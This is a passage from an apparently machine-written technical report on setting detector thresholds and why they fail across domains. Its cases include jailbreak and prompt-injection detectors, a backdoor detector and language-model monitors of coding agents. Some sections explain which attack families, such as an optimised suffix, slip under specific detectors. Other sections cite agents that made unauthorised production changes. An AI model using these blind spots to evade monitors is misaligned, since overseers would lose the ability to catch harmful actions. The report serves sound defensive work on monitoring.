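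The choice of error rate is a bigger problem for security. Harmful or relevant cases made up 44% to 67% of these test sets, but where attacks are rare, the false omission rate is low even for a useless detector, for the reason Axelsson gave. In the running example, Learn then Test would allow all 1,000 actions to pass under a 5% limit on that rate. A team in that position should instead limit the miss rate among harmful cases, or set the false omission limit far below the base rate.

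### Correcting for many thresholds

If the candidates have no natural order, the usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of candidates. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses it to decide when to accept an image classifier's answers. The study clearly shows how much is lost by using the correction, though it isn't about security.

Gogulapati compared five scores, each with 21 candidate thresholds and three sample sizes, making 315 rules. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, Gogulapati gave each rule an error level of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. A rule qualifies if the Clopper-Pearson bound on its error rate among accepted answers, calculated at that level, is below the chosen limit. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% limit, the best rule based on the entropy of the model's probabilities accepted 846 images with 15 errors, an observed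 error rate of 1.8%. An uncorrected 95% bound would be about 2.7%, and the corrected one was 4.03%.

| Labelled images | Test images accepted, entropy | Test images accepted, distance score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | No rule qualified |
| 500 | 80.6% | No rule qualified |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% |

The distance score, which measures how far an image lies from typical examples of its predicted class, was worse at ranking errors. A weak score therefore needs more data before any threshold qualifies. With 1,000 labelled images, the actual error rate among test images accepted using entropy was 2.05%, well below the 5% limit, which shows that the correction is cautious.

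The number of cases needed grows slowly as rules are added, however. With no observed errors, a single rule needs 59 accepted cases to meet a 5% limit at 95% confidence. With 315 rules, each needs 171, about three times as many. In experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that testing in a fixed order yielded substantially better thresholds than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice when the order is obvious, as it usually is for a single risk score. They also show how to enforce two limits together, such as one on misses and one on false positives, by calculating a *p*-value for each and using the larger.

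### What each guarantee covers

Two thresholds can both come with a "5% guarantee" and promise quite different things.

| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Share flagged among all harmless cases | On average over possible samples |
| Tong and colleagues' rule | Share flagged among all harmless cases | With chosen confidence, for the threshold in use |
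| Benjamini-Hochberg with conformal *p*-values | Share of harmless cases among those flagged | On average over samples and batches |
| Messoudi and Mansar's use of Learn then Test | Share of harmful cases among those passed | With chosen confidence, for the threshold in use |
| Gogulapati's bounds | Share of wrong answers among those accepted | With 95% confidence, for all 315 rules together |

None of these limits the share of all decisions that are wrong, and none promises anything about an individual case.

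Some methods give weaker guarantees than their names suggest. Conformal risk control, a relative of the conformal threshold, needs an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted answers can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold may remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, therefore claim only that their version's error rate approaches the limit as the sample grows. With a limit of 15%, their error rates on two sets of questions averaged 14.3% and 13.8%, close enough to the limit that individual runs could have exceeded it.

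All the guarantees assume that future cases resemble the sample, so they no longer hold when the traffic changes. The methods with a stated confidence also need the cases to be independent. The scorer must stay fixed, and the labels must be right. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled cases can make a rule like Tong and colleagues' too strict. Suppose the five highest-scoring of 1,000 cases labelled harmless are actually undetected attacks. A threshold set at the tenth-highest score, meant to give 1% false positives, then gives about 0.5%, because that score is only the fifth-highest among the truly harmless cases. The threshold therefore misses more attacks than it needs to.

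### Sample sizes for common limits

The table gives the number of independent, correctly labelled harmless cases needed for three false-positive limits. The counts in the first row are enough for the conformal guarantee, and those in the second are enough for 95% confidence. Both rows set the threshold at the highest harmless score, so a team that collects more than the minimum would move the threshold to a lower-ranked score. The third row uses the fourth-highest score, which keeps the expected rate just above half the limit and so loses less detection. The last row uses the 20th-highest score and suits a team that needs to predict its workload, since the true rate will usually be between 0.6 and 1.5 times the target.

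The second row also gives the number of harmless test cases needed to confirm a frozen threshold if none of them raises a false alarm. The same numbers apply to attacks when testing miss rates, so showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks takes 299 attacks without a miss.

| What the team needs | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate within the limit on average | 19 | 99 | 999 |
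| Rate within the limit with 95% confidence | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| The same, with an expected rate of at least half the limit | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |
| Rate within about 50% of the target, 95% of the time | 399 | 1,999 | 19,999 |

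## Why a threshold set in one domain fails in another

A threshold's false-positive rate and detection rate both depend on the cases being scored. Either rate can change when a team applies the same score and threshold to a new product, customer or type of attack.

Five kinds of change can break a threshold:

| What changes | Effect on a fixed threshold |
|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | The false-positive rate moves |
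| Attacks | The detection rate moves |
| Base rate | Both rates hold, but precision moves, and with it the value of a flag |
| Unit of decision | Each case gets more or fewer chances to trigger a flag |
| Scorer | The same number no longer means the same thing |

Moving to a new domain often brings several of these changes at once. Distinguishing them matters because a new threshold fixes only some of the failures they cause.

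### Different harmless traffic

Developers often set thresholds using a tidy public collection of harmless prompts. Real users write other kinds of prompts, and if those tend to score higher, a larger share of them will cross the threshold.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model break its safety rules. Four of the detectors read signals from inside the model, and a fifth measures how improbable the text is. The researchers ran all five on four open-weight models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). For each of the 20 combinations, they used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied it unchanged to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations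 with chatbots.

On WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. On ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model.

Sampling error explains little of this failure. A threshold set on 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues put the upper limit of that effect at about 9%, and most combinations exceeded it. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording also made little difference. MTK's threshold failed mainly because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. MTK compares each prompt with a stored bank of harmless and malicious examples, and some of the harmless examples came from Dolly.

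Resetting the thresholds on a separate set of ToxicChat prompts brought false positives back to around 5%, but it also showed how much of the original detection had depended on a threshold that was too low. The table gives results for one detector, a linear activation probe, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
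|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A vendor that tested this probe only on Dolly and the attacks could truthfully report 95% detection at 5% false positives on Llama-2. A customer whose users resemble ToxicChat's could match either the detection rate or the false positive rate, but not both at the same threshold.

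The four language models are old, and the two chat collections are only stand-ins for any particular product's traffic. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model, and Biswas's frozen thresholds failed the same way when harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

#### How much the shift varies

Changing domains sometimes has a much smaller effect. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on legitimate Enron emails and tested them on 801 legitimate emails from another source. The rate rose to 2.1% with a BERT classifier but was 0.6% with Claude as the scorer, which is within the 1% limit. Whether a threshold still meets its limit after the same change in traffic can therefore depend on the scorer.

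In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested an activation probe for violations of written rules. With one fixed threshold across domains, the probe's false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%, so they set a new threshold for each domain. The probe's ranking of examples held up better. When they tested it on each of eleven datasets after building it from the other ten, the average AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when they built it from the same dataset.

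*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) shows why a risk score can still rank cases well in a new domain. It presents a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and can activate with a trigger. The detector relies on a common way of speeding up language models, in which a small model proposes the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model's output diverges from the small model's predictions and it rejects more proposals, so the rejection rate can serve as a risk score.

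Harmless requests also differ in how predictable their answers are, with average rejection rates of about 17% for maths problems and 32% for summaries. A threshold of 30% would be well above the maths average but below the summary average, so it would flag many ordinary summaries. Within each kind of work, however, requests that triggered a backdoor generally scored higher than harmless ones. The AUC was 1.000 for maths, 0.979 for chat, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. When Wen and colleagues pooled all four kinds, it was 0.969, because the gap between harmless and triggered requests was usually larger than the differences between tasks. A threshold in the middle of that gap would work better across tasks than one just above the harmless maths scores.

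#### Legitimate tasks that resemble attacks

Harmless cases can also change so that they look like attacks. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop injected instructions from spreading between AI agents. It scores an agent's reply by how much text the reply shares with the emails the agent retrieved, on the theory that an agent passing on an injected instruction will copy it.

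Xiao had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol each write 192 legitimate replies, then set a separate threshold for each model. Each threshold could allow at most three false alerts in 192, but produced none because the highest scores were tied. Xiao then tested the thresholds on 192 new replies per model. The broad tasks were the same (acknowledging a message, quoting it, paraphrasing it or reusing it as a template), but the wording of the requests and the format of the emails were new. Luna's replies produced 15 false alerts (7.8%) and Sol's produced 69 (35.9%).

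A threshold at the highest of 192 scores should produce about one false alert in another 192 similar cases, so chance can't explain either result. In an earlier experiment, the two sets of replies shared request templates, and the test replies produced no false alerts. Xiao changed the requests and the email formats together, so the study can't show which one mattered. Half of the legitimate tasks also asked for copying, which is probably far more than in ordinary email, so these rates are not estimates for a real office.

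### Different attacks

A new type of attack may score lower than the attacks a team used to set the threshold. If it scores below the threshold but above most harmless cases, the AUC stays high even though the attacks are missed. The operator gets no warning, because the number of false alarms doesn't change.

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) give a clear example using a public dataset of network traffic recorded from Monday to Friday. They trained a detector on 150,000 flows (records of network connections) from Monday to Thursday, froze it with a threshold of 0.5, and replayed all 703,000 of Friday's flows in order. Friday's attacks were mainly port scans, which probe a machine for openings, and a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a target with traffic.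 The earlier days contained little similar traffic.

The detector had an AUC of 0.84 with standard features and 0.86 with entropy-based features added. Both versions raised almost no false alarms but caught only 8% of Friday's attack flows. Most attacks scored higher than most harmless traffic but below the 0.5 threshold.

The researchers also tried the threshold that maximised Youden's index on the training data, and report no improvement. That threshold, about 0.7, was higher than the original one, so it could not have caught more attacks. It would have been better to start from a limit on false alarms. The frozen detector flagged far fewer than 1% of harmless flows, so a threshold set to flag 1% of them would have been lower and would have caught at least as many attacks, possibly many more.

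Bouke and colleagues attribute the worst part of Friday, when detection was 0.5% or less, to the DDoS attack. This conflicts with their breakdown by attack type, in which the detector caught 18% of DDoS flows and only 0.1% of port scans. They may have swapped the labels of the DDoS and port scan periods, which would not affect the overall detection rate.

#### Gaps between families of attack

An average over attacks can hide the same problem. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's thresholds on real users' prompts, its average detection rate was 57% on Llama-2 and 61% on Mistral, but the rates for individual attack families varied widely.

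| Attack family | Llama-2: AUC | Llama-2: caught | Mistral: AUC | Mistral: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds an optimised suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |

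Every AUC in the table is above 0.9, even for attacks that MTK almost always missed. A weakness on one model also doesn't predict a weakness on another. MTK caught all the SAA prompts on Mistral but only 0.2% on Llama-3.

Of the 16 combinations of a model-internal detector and a language model, 11 detected fewer than 20% of attacks in at least one sizeable attack family, despite an AUC of 0.85 or more on that family. With a 1% false-positive target, no model-internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

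The researchers traced MTK's misses on SAA to the suffix. When they combined 850 harmful requests with SAA's template and suffixes, MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix moved requests that MTK would have caught to the wrong side of the threshold. The attackers who wrote these suffixes weren't trying to evade MTK, and someone who was could presumably do better.

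### A different base rate

If only the base rate changes, the false-positive rate and the detection rate stay the same, so a threshold set from a false-alarm limit still meets that limit. Precision does change, as in the earlier calculation where scorer B's precision fell from 50% to about 9%, and a threshold chosen from the costs of false alarms and missed detections can then be wrong.

For scorer B, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a flag is worthwhile when the chance of harm is at least 1/51, or about 2%. B gives its upper group a score of 0.5, which was correct at the original base rate of 2%. At another base rate, the true odds of harm are the base rate's odds multiplied by how many times as common the score is among harmful actions as among harmless ones. That ratio is 49 for the upper group and 0.254 for the lower group.

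| Base rate | True chance of harm, upper group | True chance of harm, lower group | Worth flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.005% | Neither group |
| 0.2% | 9% | 0.05% | Upper group |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | Upper group |
| 10% | 84% | 2.7% | Both groups |

B's scores stay at 0.5 and 0.005 in every row, so the system always flags the upper group. At a base rate of 0.02%, those flags cost about twice as much as the harm they prevent. At 10%, which might occur during a concentrated attack, the system still passes the lower group, even though it is now worth reviewing.

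*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured a similar failure outside security, in a system that sorts users' requests by intent and declines to answer when it isn't confident enough. Requests that the system wasn't built to handle made up about 6% of the evaluation pool. When they rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old policy were right. Correcting for the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but made the system more selective, so that it answered only 45.5% of requests.

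### A different unit of decision

Many systems score small pieces of a case and flag the whole case if any piece reaches the threshold. A document scanner may score short passages, and an agent monitor may score single actions but stop an entire session. If each of *N* harmless pieces has a chance *p* of a false alarm, and the pieces are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

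*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a detector that searches documents for hidden instructions to AI agents. The detector scores overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the last, and gives the document its highest window score. A 2,000-word document with an inserted attack has 402 windows. At a false-positive rate of 1% per window, a harmless document with that many windows would have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰² ≈ 98% chance of a false alarm.

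The researchers measured the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on 500 harmless documents of each length. The formula column below assumes a false-positive rate of 2% per window, which fits their measurements well.

| Words | Windows in a harmless document | False-positive rate, measured | False-positive rate, formula | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% | 0.9999 |
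| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% | 0.9997 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 99.97% | 0.9978 |

The detector ranks documents of the same length almost perfectly, but it flags every harmless document at 2,000 words. To keep false alarms to 5% of documents that long, the false-alarm rate per window would have to be about 0.013%.

The close fit is slightly surprising, because neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so they aren't independent. In general, the formula is only a guide. Gao points out that, without assuming independence, the rate for the whole case can be anywhere from *p* to *N* × *p*, capped at 100%. If false alarms cluster in a few unusual documents, the true rate will be near the bottom of that range.

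Agent sessions work in the same way. Scorer B flags 1.5% of harmless actions, so about 14% of harmless sessions would contain a flag in a product with ten actions per session, and about 54% would in a product with 50, even if the actions were of the same kind. Applying a threshold set on long inputs to short ones causes misses instead. A threshold set on the highest score in a long document has to be strict because there are hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, and it will be needlessly strict for a single paragraph.

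A threshold set in the right unit can still fail for the other reasons. In Gao's test on tasks that an agent attempted ten times, thresholds meant to limit the per-task false alarm rate to 10% gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

### A different scorer

Replacing the scorer has the same effect as moving a threshold from B to C in the running example. The new scorer may rank cases well but give higher or lower scores than the old one. This shift is easy to overlook when the scorer is a language model, because the scale and the written instructions can stay the same when the model changes.

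Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 language models as monitors of coding agents. The team inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into recordings of real coding sessions. Each model read 2,904 sessions and rated the failure's severity from 1 to 10 using a written rubric.

The models differed widely on two of the examples. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the other, an agent committed a website token to a file but correctly explained that tokens of this type are public by design. Apollo Research gave these failures reference severities of 8 and 2.

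| Model | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, three of these models would flag the production run and four would let it through. A threshold of 5 would flag only the production run with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and both Gemini models, but with GPT-5.4 it would also flag the harmless token. No threshold separates the two sessions for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each gave both the same score.

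Apollo Research chose these examples to illustrate disagreement, so they are more extreme than usual. Over all sessions, the better models ranked severity much as the reference did. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the reference scores when extended reasoning was turned off. But their scores differed from the reference by about one point on average, enough to change the decision for many sessions near a threshold.

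The reference scores also came from language models, through a pipeline of several models that had access to what failure had been inserted. The team adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand. A model can therefore do well by sharing the pipeline's biases, which weakens any claim about which model is most accurate. The finding that matters for thresholds, that the models disagree with one another, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the reference scores.

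A scorer can also change while its name and code stay the same. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples in MTK's bank with examples shaped like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold to give 5% false positives. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A detector therefore needs retesting on every type of attack after its examples are updated, including types the update wasn't meant to affect.

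### Which failures a new threshold can repair

When a threshold fails in a new domain, a team can use labelled cases from that domain to check whether the problem is the threshold or the score itself. If another threshold catches enough attacks within the false-alarm limit, the team only needs to change the threshold. If none does, the score does not separate attacks from harmless cases well enough in that domain, and the team needs a different score.

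| Case | AUC in the new setting | What a new threshold can do |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard on four kinds of request | 0.874 to 1.000 | Repair most of the failure |
| Hidden instructions in longer documents | 0.998 or more | Repair it almost completely |
| MTK on Llama-2, SAA attacks | 0.942 | Repair it, with more false positives |
| Friday's network attacks | 0.84 to 0.86 | Catch more attacks, at an uncertain cost |
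| Injected instructions against legitimate replies | 0.527 | Very little |
| Network detector moved to another dataset | 0.530 | Very little |
| Compliance probe moved between safety and regulatory data | 0.55 and 0.48 | Very little |

The document detector is the clearest case of a failure that a new threshold can repair. At every document length, some threshold would have caught at least 95% of the attacks without flagging any harmless test documents. A new threshold can also adjust for a change in the base rate, because that change doesn't alter the ROC curve, but even the best threshold may give poor precision.

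Lowering MTK's threshold on Llama-2 enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised detection of SAA attacks from 11.4% to 100%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden the extra false alarms would be. With scores so tightly bunched, ordinary sampling error in the threshold could also determine whether the system catches nearly all of these attacks or hardly any.

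A high AUC doesn't guarantee that changing the threshold will fix a failing detector. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA attacks, but at the threshold used it caught 0.2% of them while flagging 3.2% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold would help only if MTK started catching the attacks before false alarms became intolerable, and the AUC doesn't show the false-alarm rate at which that would happen.

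In the last three rows of the table, the scores no longer rank cases usefully. Bouke and colleagues trained a detector on entropy-based features from one dataset and applied it to another with the same features. Its AUC of 0.530 was barely better than guessing, and it caught 6.4% of attacks. Sadhu and colleagues got a similar result when they built their probe without any safety data and tested it on safety data, and again when they did this with regulatory data. The probe could still rank cases from a new dataset if it had been built partly from similar datasets, but it could not rank them across these two broad families, so no threshold would have worked there.

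A detector can also fail to separate one type of attack from harmless prompts even when its average performance is high. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an average AUC of 0.938 over the twelve jailbreak families, but only 0.586 on SAA. HiddenDetect, another detector, had an AUC of 0.090 on the same attacks, so it nearly always ranked them below harmless prompts. A threshold low enough to catch them would flag almost everything.

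*Available Guardrails* simulated a change in which the requests looked the same but the right answers were different. With a 5% change, new labels made it possible to find a policy whose answers were 91.3% correct, but the system answered only about half as many requests. With a 10% change, no policy met the requirement, so the system answered no requests.

Xiao's text-similarity score is the clearest example of lost separation. Raising the threshold cut false alerts on Luna's replies from 70 to 15, but of the 19 replies that carried a working injected instruction, it also cut the number detected from 11 to 1. Over both of Xiao's experiments, the AUC for distinguishing such replies from legitimate ones was 0.527. The AUC was 0.41 in one experiment and 0.64 in the other, so the exact value is uncertain, but neither experiment suggests a useful score.

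A threshold set in one domain fails in another because the score measures copying, and users often ask agents to copy. Xiao showed this with 64 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the task, retrieved text and reply were identical, and only the policy on whether the agent could share the information differed. Any score computed from the text alone is the same for both cases, so every threshold gets exactly one of them wrong. When the policy was part of the input, all 128 decisions could be correct.

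## Tuning a threshold for each domain

If a threshold fails in a new domain but the score still separates harmful from harmless cases there, a team can usually fix the problem by setting a new threshold on cases from that domain. The team should decide how it will choose the threshold before it sees any outcomes, so that it doesn't simply pick the number that tests best.

### The procedure

1. **Define the domain.** Use something the system knows when a case arrives, such as the product, the customer or the type of input.
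2. **Collect recent harmless cases from the domain.** Add harmful ones if the rule for choosing the threshold needs them.
3. **Run the score without acting on it.** The system records a score for every case, while the existing protections make the decisions.
4. **Apply the chosen rule,** whether it uses costs, a false-alarm limit or reviewer capacity.
5. **Freeze the threshold** and record the rule and data that produced it.
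6. **Test it on later cases** from the same domain.
7. **Set the next review.** Choose a date, or a signal such as a new model version or a jump in the share of cases flagged.

The team has to define the domains before looking at the outcomes, because some groups will look unusual by chance. Suppose a threshold works equally well for 20 customers. If the team checks each customer's false-positive rate against a 95% range, about one will still fall outside it, and a special threshold for that customer would only fit noise.

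Running the score silently matters because an enforced threshold changes the data. A user may rewrite a prompt after the system blocks it, and nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm.

The team should test the old and new thresholds on the same cases, so that a difference in results can't come from a difference in cases. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) uses this design for a medical classifier, setting the new threshold on 10% of the local images and comparing it with the old one on the other 90%.

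A team can tune thresholds by domain and still fix them in advance if it fixes the rule for calculating them. Suppose the rule is to flag anything at or above the tenth-highest score among 999 recent harmless cases in the domain. That might give 0.62 for a customer-support assistant and 0.81 for a coding agent, and anyone using the same rule and data would get the same numbers. Raising the 0.62 to 0.70 after seeing the test results would break the rule.

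A local threshold can also go out of date. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, set thresholds on the earlier part of recordings from cloud applications and tested them on the later part. They used a benchmark where 100 is a perfect score and false alarms can make the score negative. The same type of model scored 95 on a recording from one application and −159 on a recording from another, where normal behaviour had drifted from what the model had learned.

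### Adjusting a probability to a new base rate

If two domains differ only in their base rates, a team with a calibrated score can calculate the correction. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the formula and credits it to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues. With *p* for the old probability, *b* for the old base rate and *b*′ for the new one:

new probability = (*b*′/*b*) × *p* / [(*b*′/*b*) × *p* + ((1 − *b*′)/(1 − *b*)) × (1 − *p*)]

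Scorer B gives its upper group a probability of 0.5 at a base rate of 2%. If the base rate falls to 0.2%, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the other term in the denominator is (0.998/0.98) × 0.5 = 0.509. The new probability is 0.05/0.559, or about 0.09.

The team can then apply its cost-based threshold of 1/51 to the adjusted scores, or it can leave the scores unadjusted and raise the threshold to 0.17, which flags the same actions. Adjusting the scores and also raising the threshold would count the change in base rate twice. Multiplying every probability by the ratio of the base rates is not a valid adjustment, because the result can exceed 1. If the base rate rose from 2% to 10%, for example, a probability of 0.5 would become 2.5.

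The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that the distribution of scores is the same as before among harmful cases and among harmless ones. Tasche points out that the AUC would then stay the same, so the formula doesn't apply if the AUC changes by more than chance would explain. An unchanged AUC doesn't prove that the formula applies, because the AUC also stays the same if all the scores rise but keep their order.

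A team can run another check that doesn't require labels. At a base rate of 0.2%, B should give a score of 0.5 to about 168 of every 10,000 actions. If it gives that score to 500, either the base rate is much higher than the team thought or the scores have shifted.

Estimating the new base rate is often the hardest part. If a team labels 1,000 random actions and finds two harmful ones, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Over that range, B's 0.5 could mean a chance of harm anywhere from 1% to 26%, so the team couldn't tell whether the upper group was worth flagging.

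### Evidence that local tuning restores the intended rate

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested local tuning on a detector of adversarial images, which are images slightly altered to fool a classifier. They set a threshold on 5,000 clean harmless images, aiming for 5% false positives, and applied it to harmless images with five kinds of distortion. They then set a new threshold for each kind, leaving the detector unchanged.

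| Harmless images | False positives, original threshold | False positives, local threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness changed | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast changed | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blurred | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise added | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelated | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Local thresholds brought every false-positive rate to between 4.5% and 5.4%. Statistical theory predicts this result, because the images for setting and testing each threshold were random halves of one collection with the same distortion. Rates would be harder to control in real traffic, where the test cases come later than the cases used to set the threshold. The comparison also covers only false positives, and resetting a threshold can greatly reduce detection, as it did for Tehabsim and colleagues.

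Synthetic cases are a risky substitute for local ones. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) studied thresholds for the European Union's border-control system, which compares a traveller's face with the photo in a travel document. EU rules set error targets for the central system but don't specify how member states should set their own thresholds. Apila used two collections of synthetic faces to set thresholds that would wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs showing different people. The resulting thresholds were 0.49 for one collection and 0.64 for the other.

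On real portraits taken under controlled conditions, the threshold of 0.49 rejected no genuine pairs, and false matches were far below the target. The threshold of 0.64 rejected 0.3% of genuine pairs on those portraits, but 28% on photos with more varied lighting and expressions. The threshold from one synthetic collection also did not work on another. On the collection that had produced 0.64, the threshold of 0.49 accepted 2.4% of pairs of different people, 24 times the target.

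The threshold also affected security against morphs, which blend two faces so that two people can share one document. At a threshold of 0.49, the system matched 73% of morphs to both people, compared with 14% at 0.64. Apila concludes that synthetic faces are useful for preliminary settings, but that final thresholds normally need real data from the place of use. The study supports this advice only indirectly. It shows that thresholds set on substitute data often fail, but it did not test one set on real border images, and it used only one small recognition model.

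Unlabelled local data may be a better substitute. *CyberCane* (2026) tested this for phishing detectors with a 1% limit on false positives. The method fits two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled incoming mail, treats the lower curve as legitimate mail and sets the threshold from it. On older email collections, this largely corrected the false positive rate of the best conventional detector, bringing it to between 0.2% and 3.4%. On a newer collection, conventional detectors still flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate mail. The method is easy enough to try, but the team would still need some labelled mail to check whether it had worked.

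### How much there is to gain

*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared tuned thresholds with the default of 0.5 across 45 classification tasks and four types of model, with 2,025 model fits in total. For each model, Musayev chose the threshold with the highest F1 on separate validation data and applied it to test data. Tuning raised F1 by 0.059 on average, helping in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and hurting in 31.

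| Harmless cases per harmful case | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.100 |
| More than 100 | +0.045 |

The gain was largest at moderate imbalance and smaller when harmful cases were very rare. Musayev suggests that this is because there are then too few validation examples to choose a stable threshold, which is plausible but untested.

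This pattern is weak evidence for security, partly because none of the 45 tasks involves security oversight. Thirty are synthetic, and the other 15 come from just three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. Only one real task has more than 15 harmless cases per harmful one, and none has more than 40, so the decline at the rare end comes entirely from synthetic data. The most extreme task has 178 harmless cases per harmful one, whereas a base rate of 0.2% means 499.

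Musayev separately analysed one real dataset of rare events, credit card transactions with 577 legitimate ones for every fraud. Tuning changed F1 on this dataset by between −0.002 and +0.057, depending on the model. The random forest gained nothing here, although it gained the most of any model across the 45 tasks (0.101). So even if tuning makes no difference on a public dataset, a team can't assume it is unnecessary for its own product.

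Calibration error didn't predict which models would benefit. Its correlation with the gain was −0.09, and the Brier score's was only 0.14. The threshold that maximises F1 can be well below 0.5 even for a perfectly calibrated score, which makes this result less surprising.

The study also compares tuned thresholds with a threshold of 0.5, which few careful teams would use for rare harms. The gain from tuning each domain separately could be much smaller when compared with one well-chosen threshold for all domains.

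### When to pool small domains

Small domains may not have enough harmless cases to set a reliable threshold. Pooling their cases with those of other domains gives a steadier threshold, but a biased one if the domains differ. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states that, for estimates in general, a fixed shared value is better than the local estimate when its squared distance from the true local value is less than the variance of the local estimate. If a local threshold has a standard error of 0.05, for example, the shared threshold is better when it is less than 0.05 away from the true local value.

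The true distance is unknown, and small domains give little evidence about it. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) warns that a small labelled sample may not show whether harmless cases from different sources are compatible. Before they see outcomes, teams should therefore decide which domains to pool based on what they already know about them, such as a shared product or input format.

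Yun and colleagues compared thresholds set with and without pooling, in an analysis that compared each image with its unaltered original. A threshold set only on cropped images flagged 27% of flipped images and 22% of noisy ones, although the target was 5%. When they pooled all three kinds, the rates ranged from 4.3% to 5.6%. The pooled threshold caught 88% of attacks, compared with 96% for the threshold set on cropped images. Pooling protects harmless cases in the domains with high scores, but it can reduce detection in the others.

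Partial pooling is a compromise for domains with some data of their own:

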